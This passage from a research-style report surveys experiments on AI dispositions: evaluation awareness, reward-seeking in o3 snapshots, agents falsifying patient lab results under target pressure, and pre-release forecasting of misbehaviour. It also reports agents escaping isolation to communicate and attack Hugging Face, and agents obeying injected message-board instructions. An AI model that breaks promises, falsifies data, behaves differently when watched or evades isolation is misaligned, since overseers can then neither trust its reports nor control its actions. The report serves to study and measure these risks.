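where A makes the highest value 1. For a band from −2 to 2 with the paper's standard settings, the chance of success is 100% at θ = 0, about 54% at θ = 2 and 17% at θ = 3. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the formula becomes the one for ability.

The team tested four dispositions, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer without enough knowledge. They instructed 12 language models to lean towards one extreme or the other, and in most cases the measured disposition moved as intended. They then added dispositions to predictors that already used the 18 ability demands. Across six existing benchmarks, this raised the average AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was unfamiliar to the predictor and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 when it was familiar. Dispositions therefore have a counterpart to ability minus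 demand, but so far it has added little to predictions of whether a system answers correctly. The gain might be larger for behaviour that depends less on ability, such as whether a system cheats, but these benchmarks don't measure that.

The units are also less settled than those for ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 dispositions, including the need for power and Machiavellianism. One language model wrote questions for chosen bands, and another judged the band of each finished question without seeing the intended answer. Their bands matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 questions, and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. One level is a large error here because each question is meant to distinguish between two neighbouring levels.

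Even with better units, a system's position on such a scale would depend partly on its instructions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues moved most systems a long way along the scale just by changing their instructions. A trend in dispositions across systems therefore means little unless researchers hold the instructions constant or treat them as a second axis.

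## Experiments on the conditions that change AI dispositions

An experiment can help show why a disposition changed, because researchers can keep the system the same and change one condition. A trend across systems rarely shows this, because systems differ in many ways. Suppose a system breaks a rule in 5% of tests under one condition and in 35% under another. A behavioural model based only on the 5% result will underestimate the rate by 30 percentage points under the second condition, which makes that condition a candidate axis of validity.

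### Whether the system recognises a test

Safety tests predict how a system will behave in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Evaluation awareness, meaning the system's recognition that it is being tested, could make its behaviour differ. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A system could recognise a test without mentioning it or changing its behaviour.

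In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. To measure recognition, they had each model judge whether recorded chats came from evaluations or from ordinary use. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Much of this skill came from noticing the format. When the researchers used some evaluation prompts that looked casual and some ordinary prompts that looked like benchmark questions, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and several of the better models dropped to about chance.

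To see whether such cues change behaviour, they added different framings to 200 harmful requests and counted how often 35 systems complied:

| What the prompt added | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Two other framings left the average at 18.1%. The statements about reality and grading both reduced compliance, perhaps because either one prompts a system to be careful. They should have had opposite effects if perceived testing were a single scale from "real" to "test". Some individual systems changed much more than the average. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one system's compliance by 30 percentage points, and mentioning reality or grading lowered some systems' compliance by as much as 44 points. Of the 140 combinations of system and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant change.

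The team presented 2,587 tasks to one system, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, both as real and as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% when the tasks were presented as real to 10.7% when they were presented as hypothetical, but compliance stayed at about 11% and ambiguous answers increased. Answering a hypothetical request may also do less harm than answering a real one, so a model could answer it more freely without suspecting a test.

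A more direct experiment changed the internal activity of another system, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers found the direction in which its activity differed between test-like and ordinary prompts, then pushed the activity along it while the system answered. Pushing towards "test" raised the share of harmful requests it complied with by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing towards "ordinary use" lowered it by the same amount. Pushes in random directions had no such effect. This shows that the internal signal can influence behaviour, but the effect was the opposite of the usual worry, which is that systems behave better when they detect a test.

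Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the systems. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated (−0.79). Systems that were better at recognising tests tended to change their compliance less in response to framing. They conclude that the term covers at least three weakly related things: an internal signal, an ability to recognise tests that mostly tracks the tests' format, and how easily rewording disrupts that ability. With only 32 to 36 systems, the study could easily have missed correlations weaker than about 0.35, so the measures may still be loosely related.

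Systems also seldom mention information that can be read from their internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six systems with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using a probe, a simple formula that reads one quantity from a network's internal activity. At its best layer in each system, the probe separated tests from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet another language model, which graded each system's answers to a set of honesty tests, found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's reading on each prompt was almost unrelated to whether the answer showed awareness, with correlations below 0.19. In the Olmo 3 systems, the internal distinction was already present after pretraining and became clearer in the first stage of post-training. The probe may partly detect differences in style between real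 chats and test questions, although similar probes in Nayan and colleagues' study still worked after the researchers reworded the prompts.

Systems' own remarks about being tested seem to have little effect on their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that behaviour hardly changes when a reasoning system says it is being tested. A forum post, *the prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace*, reports that an apparent 22-point effect of such remarks disappeared in a fresh sample. These findings concern what a system says itself, so they don't contradict the effects of telling a system that its situation is real or graded.

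Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading system's alignment because the system so often said it was being tested. If Knecht and colleagues are right, frequent remarks about being tested are a weak reason to discard results. A lack of such remarks is also a weak reason to trust results, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open systems almost never mention testing, even in scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaviour.

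### What the system believes earns reward

A system that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. "Belief" here means information that a system has absorbed in training and may act on. The method has three steps:

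1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the system further on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI systems behave, so the system has no behaviour to imitate. Putting the same information in a prompt would work less well, because a capable system might disbelieve it or realise it is being tested. The swap matters because a system that learned only the grader's preference might assume the developers shared it.

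The researchers applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the system had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing the job. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Snapshot | Grader wants the job done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the job done | Gap |
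|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A system that followed its leadership would have shown the reverse pattern. Someone who tested the late snapshot only while it believed graders rewarded honesty would have predicted that it rarely broke promises. The gap also widened in a second task that tempted the system to falsify a report.

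Differences in percentages are hard to compare near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to move. The researchers therefore used log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, in their wider tests. In log-odds, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The wider tests measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the grader's influence relative to users, leadership or the law grew during training, though the growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The balance among those other three changed much less, so the system had not just become more responsive to all documents.

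The method also detected a difference in systems whose training by Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This is strong evidence that beliefs about reward can change a disposition, but the evidence that the effect grows with training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The snapshots also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no effect in another system would be hard to interpret.

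### Pressure to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested what AI systems do when they can't meet a target honestly. In one of its 40 scenarios, an AI agent has to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One system changed other patients' laboratory results to make those patients qualify.

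Each scenario has two versions with the same files and tools. The mandated version tells the agent that it must reach the target, while the incentivised version only explains what depends on reaching it. A panel of language models judged whether each run included an intentional violation of ethical, legal or safety rules. Across 12 systems, the violation rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

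The wording of the target made less difference than the choice of system. In the 473 comparable pairs of runs, the system broke the rules in both versions in 109 pairs, only in the mandated version in 50, only in the incentivised version in 30, and in neither in 284. Overall, systems broke the rules in 34% of runs with mandated targets and 29% of runs with incentivised ones. Both versions set a target, so the benchmark can't measure how often the same systems would break the rules without pressure.

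Larger systems were sometimes safer and sometimes less safe. The violation rate rose from 28.8% in the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss to 36.2% in the 120-billion-parameter version, partly because the larger one examined its tools more closely and found weaknesses to exploit. In the Qwen3.6 family, the rate fell from 43.8% in the smaller system to 28.8% in the larger one. Newer generations were safer in five of nine product families and less safe in the other four. Only two changes in the violation rate were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT.

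An agent's assigned role may matter more than how forcefully the prompt states the target. In two scenarios, agents checked experimental data against statistical thresholds and wrote a report. Agents preparing a journal article committed violations in 66.7% of runs, and those preparing a grant renewal did so in 4.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that institutional framing could explain the difference. But they compared only two scenarios, with at most 24 runs of each, and some other detail might be responsible. Role is therefore a suspected axis that needs a test that varies only the role.

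These percentages are mainly useful for comparing systems under the same pressure. They don't estimate how often systems break rules at work, because the scenarios are synthetic and the researchers designed them to make the target conflict with the rules.

### Capability and consistency across settings

More capable systems may be easier to predict in new settings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine systems on three kinds of judgement: which patients to screen for kidney disease, which player is secretly the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment will give the higher result. It used 500 cases of each kind and asked about each case in 16 ways.

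Some prompts called for a probability and others for a decision. A decision prompt could include an instruction to act if the probability is above 20%, a statement that missing a true case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or a bet that gains four points if the event happens and loses one otherwise. All three imply the same rule, since a 4-to-1 ratio makes acting worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

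Smolin and Wilder's behavioural model assumes that a single number z, interpreted as the system's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. The chance p of choosing to act is then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β · ln(z/(1 − z))

where α and β are constants fitted to each prompt. The model infers z from some of the answers and uses it to predict the others.

For the most capable systems, this predictive model ranked pairs of unseen answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. It remained accurate when the researchers fitted it to two of the three subjects and tested it on the third, or when they left out one way of presenting the decision. Predictions for weaker systems lost much more accuracy in these tests. Weaker systems were also more sensitive to wording, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

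Capability therefore appears to extend this behavioural model's domain of applicability. But the nine systems also differ in age and training, so capability may not be the cause. The experiment covers only single decisions, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that systems become less consistent when they reason for longer. Even in single decisions, the same system could reach different beliefs about the same case. In two systems the researchers examined more closely, about half the variation in stated probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning the system happened to follow.

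Greater consistency also doesn't imply better behaviour. A system with coherent beliefs may act on them as reliably when it cheats to reach a target as when it works honestly.

### How much depends on which system it is

If systems share most of their tendencies, developers can use measurements of older systems to predict a new one. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how far this works for 12 systems on nine sets of behavioural tests. Three of the 12 were reasoning versions of others in the group. Within each set, the researchers measured how often a system showed some behaviour under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each academic subject. They then estimated the share of the variation that was specific to the system:

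system-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the system's rates and the average rates of the other systems, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56.

The share was about 0.04 for ability on exam questions, where largely the same subjects were hard for different systems. It was about 0.10 for cheating on the grading of a task, but as high as 0.97 in tests of whether agents followed a company's policies. The behavior of other systems is therefore a good guide to which tasks will prompt a new system to cheat, but a poor guide to where it will break a company's policies. Blandfort and Pawar use the figures to rank the tests, because the values depend on which systems are compared and on estimates of noise.

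The share also leaves out differences in overall level, because correlation doesn't measure them. If one system cheats 1%, 2% and 3% of the time on three kinds of task, and another cheats 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on the same three, their rates are perfectly correlated. A developer who knew only the pattern across tasks would not know whether the system cheated rarely or often.

Asking the system about itself did not fill the gap. The table shows how well different sources predicted the measured rates, averaged over systems and tests, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

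| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The system, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The system, about AI in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The system, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The system, about AI in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other systems, about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
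| Measured behaviour of other systems | 0.53 |

Systems seem able to predict something about how AI assistants behave, but little that is specific to themselves. Leading systems did not predict detectably better than smaller ones. Systems also gave flattering answers about themselves. On tests where a high rate was harmful, the rates they predicted from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general.

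By contrast, the probabilities given by the best systems in Smolin and Wilder's experiment predicted their decisions very well. Those systems were estimating the chance of an outside event, such as a patient having kidney disease, just before acting on the estimate, which is a different task from predicting one's own conduct under pressure. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, systems that had broken the rules later judged between 61% and 96% of their own violations to be unethical, so knowing that an act was wrong had not prevented it.

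### Stakes and real opportunity

In these experiments, a prompt may describe stakes, such as a clinical trial that will close or a supervisor who wants honesty, but nothing outside the test depends on the answer. Nayan and colleagues' comparison of real and hypothetical tasks changed only how the prompt described the stakes.

Stakes and opportunity are separate variables. In the simple calculation from the theory of takeover, a system attempts takeover when its chance of success s exceeds L/(G + L). The stakes determine the gain G and the loss L, while the opportunity determines s. An experimenter can describe different values of all three to the system. If its behaviour stays the same, either it is indifferent to the stakes or it doesn't believe the description, and the experimenter can't tell which from that result alone.

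Training on documents might make such a description more convincing. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other dispositions that evaluation awareness obscures. They are unsure it will keep working, because a more capable system might notice that someone planted the belief. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection to faked opportunities in general.

Researchers could test a system with real but small stakes by giving it control of a modest budget, or permissions that they can easily withdraw, and measuring how its behaviour changes as they increase either one. This would show a trend over the range that is safe to test. Predictions about dangerous stakes would still be extrapolations, because a system that is waiting for higher stakes might behave well throughout the safe range.

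### When one condition changes the effect of another

Most of these experiments vary one or two conditions. Kaplan's experiment shows that developers can badly mispredict the combined effect of several conditions if they measure each effect separately and add up the results.

He trained copies of a small reasoning system, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked 30 new questions, each in six wordings, about whether the system would turn down money, access or influence that its task didn't require. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

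| Harmful share of the training answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

If the two effects were additive, the columns would match, but at a harmful share of 75% they differ by 29 points. With reasoning on, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points, so the system would have passed his test. An operator who then turned reasoning off to save money would be using a system with a very different disposition. Readings of the system's internal activity had changed steadily as the harmful share increased, which suggests that reasoning kept the change out of the answers without reversing it. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text also seemed to hide part of the change, although that result is less certain.

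Reasoning doesn't always make behaviour safer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that systems exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the size of the increase varied considerably between systems. Kaplan's result also comes from one small system, Qwen. The other system he tested, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase, and its answers worsened in much the same way as Qwen's did with reasoning off.

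Interactions appear in the other experiments too. Beliefs about the grader made a 16-point difference early in o3's training and a 78-point difference late in it. A mandated target raised gpt-oss-120b's violation rate from 27.5% to 45.0%, whereas GPT-5.5's rate was slightly higher with an incentive, at 25.0% against 17.5%. The GPT-5.5 difference is only three runs out of 40, so it may be due to chance. Kaplan also checked whether the questions that most resembled tests showed less change than the others, and they did not.

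Researchers have to vary conditions together to find interactions between them. *SchemeArena* (2026) does this for scheming by building scenarios from separate factors. It tests whether agents scheme without encouragement, and separately whether they succeed when given guidance, so that a lack of willingness isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. The number of runs needed grows quickly as conditions are added. Seven conditions with two settings each give 128 combinations, and running Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios in every one would take 5,120 runs per system. Varying the length of an interaction and the number of agents would add more.

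The table lists the candidate axes. "Measured" means that experiments or comparisons have found an effect in at least one system, not that anyone has located a boundary that applies to all systems.

| Candidate axis | Evidence so far | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived testing | Mentioning reality or grading lowered harmful compliance by 5 to 6 points on average (Nayan and colleagues) | Measured, but not a single quantity | Few results from leading systems |
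| Belief about reward | Gap in promise-breaking grew from 16 to 78 points during training (Højmark and colleagues) | Measured | One training run, mostly short tasks |
| Target pressure | 34% violations with mandated targets, 29% with incentives (Li and colleagues) | Wording measured | No comparison without a target |
| Assigned role | 66.7% against 4.5% violations in two similar scenarios (Li and colleagues) | Suspected | No test that changes only the role |
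| Reasoning setting | 29-point difference after training on 75% harmful answers (Kaplan) | Measured | One small system |
| Capability | Stronger systems were more predictable across settings (Smolin and Wilder) | Measured for single decisions | Long tasks, and separating capability from training |
| Identity of the system | System-specific share of variation from 0.04 to 0.97 (Blandfort and Pawar) | Measured | Depends on the comparison group and omits overall level |
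| Real stakes and opportunity | Described or simulated situations only | Impossible to test safely at the dangerous end | Whether results at small real stakes carry over to large ones |

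## Forecasts of AI behaviour checked after release

Experiments can show that a condition changes an AI system's behaviour, but not how often misbehaviour will occur once millions of people use the system. A developer can test whether it can predict that rate by committing to a forecast before seeing any results and then comparing it with real use. OpenAI has done this for a system in its GPT-5 series. Anthropic has a method for forecasting behaviours too rare to show up in ordinary tests, but it has checked the method only on larger sets of artificial queries.

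### Replaying old conversations with a new system

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, which works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current system, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased system write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known kinds.
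4. Count how often each kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, count again in real conversations, using the same grading instructions.

Conventional safety tests use prompts that developers chose for their difficulty, so the failure rate on them is not the rate in ordinary use. Replayed conversations contain different kinds of requests in roughly the same proportions as ordinary use, and they give a system few signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all conventional evaluations.

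The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four systems, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as extremist propaganda, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing search results.

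Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the system's release, and a revised version on 20 April, after improving the simulation. By then people were already using GPT-5.4, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

### Good on direction, mixed on rates

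The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier systems misbehave. It predicted more misbehaviour in use if a new system failed on more of these prompts than its predecessor did. The second assumed that every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same.

Challenging prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no system failed on any prompt, so they predicted no direction. The gap was smaller over all 27 comparisons, where the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

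The predicted rates were also close to the real ones in most cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that separates common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour will correlate well with them. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation is just under 0.9 for the simulation and nearly the same for a forecast of no change.

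In the registered comparison, the simulation did not beat that assumption. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. These four behaviours show how much the results varied (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
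|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a system uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of the behaviour's rate was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have given an estimate too low by a factor of about three. The method was better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting how often it would occur, since a search of simulated replies would have revealed it before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

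Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the assumption of no change on eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, only which changes the simulation predicts. The simulation predicted a change of 1.5 times or more for eight behaviours, and it beat the assumption of no change on only four of them.

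### Separating the two sources of error

A replay can go wrong because people talk to the new system about different things, or because the simulation doesn't run the system as it runs in use. The team separated the two with a third measurement, made after release. They took GPT-5.4's own real conversations and had GPT-5.4 regenerate the replies. Write F for the forecast, S for the rate in this second simulation and A for the actual rate. Then

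F/A = (F/S) · (S/A)

F and S come from the same simulator but different conversations, so F/S measures the effect of the change in conversations. S and A come from the same system and the same conversations, so S/A measures how unfaithful the simulated environment is. The two errors can cancel. If F is 30, S is 15 and A is 30, the forecast is exactly right, but only because F/S is 2 and S/A is 1/2.

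For GPT-5.4, the worst errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that serves users, and they have since fixed that difference. Tools are a harder problem, because the result of a web search or a command depends on things outside the conversation that may have changed.

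A change in conversations is a covariate shift, while an unfaithful environment changes the relation, as overloading did for the spring.

The change in conversations may have mattered less only because the four systems were so similar. OpenAI released them all within about seven months, and people probably used them in much the same way. Williams and colleagues also replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to 2.44 with the older ones, although WildChat's users may also differ from today's in other ways. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under a single system than from one system to the next. The team therefore suggests replaying only the most recent conversations, and warns that its results don't show how well the method would work on a system that can do something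 quite new.

### Coding agents and later releases

An agent that writes software may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased system use the real tools could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, such as a leak or deleted data. OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. To test how realistic the simulations were, a language model compared a real record with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. That share rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator also had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

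OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several systems, was 0.76%. Replay may therefore be losing one of its main advantages, which is that models rarely recognise it as a test.

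The system card also reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than its predecessors' did. The graders rely on that reasoning to detect deception. The same graders count misbehaviour before and after release, so any misbehaviour they consistently miss is absent from both counts, and the forecast still looks accurate.

Few forecasts have had a fair check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation had changed so much since the GPT-5.5 forecasts that the company could not fairly compare those forecasts with the outcomes. As of July 2026, that left GPT-5.4 as the only release with both blind forecasts and a check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another and predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content than from GPT-5.5, and about 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health. Comparing two simulations removes any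 error they share. For example, if both produce half the real rate, the ratio between them is still right. However, the comparison doesn't remove an error that affects only the new system.

### Forecasting behaviours too rare to count

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

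Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, present Anthropic's way around this. A query that gets a harmless reply today might get a harmful one if somebody sent it 10,000 times. Each query therefore has a risk p, the probability that one reply to it shows the behaviour, and researchers can measure p even when it is small. They can sample many replies or, if they are looking for one particular answer, calculate its probability from the ones the system assigns to each token. The forecast then takes three steps:

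1. Convert each query's risk into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line that relates each score to how rare it is.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

If one query in n scores at least ψ(n), the line is

ψ(n) = A + B · ln n

where A and B are the fitted constants. Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The riskiest has a p of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth riskiest, which marks the top 1 in 100, has a p of 1 in a million. A line through these two points has A = −3.44 and B = 0.176, and it gives the last three rows of this table:

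| Riskiest one query in | Score | Risk p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | about 1 in 15 |

The system would thus almost certainly never misbehave in the test, but from the results the developer would expect one of 100,000 queries to make it misbehave about once in 60 tries. Small risks also add up across queries. If each of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 risk of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

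#### How accurate the extrapolation was

The main tests concerned instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to a few of them and used a much larger set to represent real use. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, some with as few as 100 test queries, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more.

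A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, did worse. Its average error was equivalent to a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

The researchers also tested whether any set of background instructions, such as telling the system to act as a medical assistant, would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most useful when no instructions in the test have yet made the bad answer the likelier one, and in those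 cases the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18.

Jones and colleagues used the same generator for the test queries and the larger set, so their comparison tests only whether the method can extrapolate to more queries of the same kind. They did not compare any forecast with real use.

#### What has to stay true of the tail

The forecast assumes that, on a logarithmic scale, the share of queries above a given score keeps falling in a straight line from the ten riskiest test queries to the riskiest query in use. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this, because one of the few tail shapes it allows, the Gumbel pattern, produces such a line. The researchers argue for the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the scaling laws for training, and they found that many, but not all, of the tails they measured were roughly straight. They acknowledge that a test may be too small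 to reach the part of the tail where the line holds.

Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. Such a prediction can fail because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly. A language model could have a similar problem if a rare kind of query works differently from the rest. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, so the fitted line would almost certainly reflect only the other queries. But 100,000 queries in use would probably include at least one with the trick, and its risk would be 1 in 2 instead of the 1 in 60 that the line predicts.

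### Situations that the records leave out

Both methods rely on future situations resembling recorded ones. Attackers who learn from their failures will send different queries, and users will try new things with a more capable system. A replay can also measure only behaviour that appears in its sample. The tail method can work with behaviour that never appears in an ordinary test, but it still needs several queries with a measurable risk. If a system would misbehave only when it had a real chance of taking over, its risk could be practically zero on every recorded query, in which case neither method would detect the problem.

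Records can also leave out a whole variable, such as the number of agents that interact. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which many OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. According to the report, they also attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A replay that runs each conversation separately can't show how behaviour changes as more agents interact.

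Multiplying the rate for one agent by the number of agents doesn't solve this. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting up a channel that others can use. A test of a single agent would almost never reveal this, but among 3,000 agents the chance that at least one sets up a channel is 95%. Once one has, the others only have to find it, which may be much easier than creating one.

OpenAI has since begun to develop tests of communication between agents. In one, an agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board that contains instructions to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none. This test measures how an agent responds to messages that researchers wrote in advance. To find the number of agents at which predictions based on single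 agents begin to fail, researchers would have to run the same tasks with one, ten, a hundred and a thousand agents.
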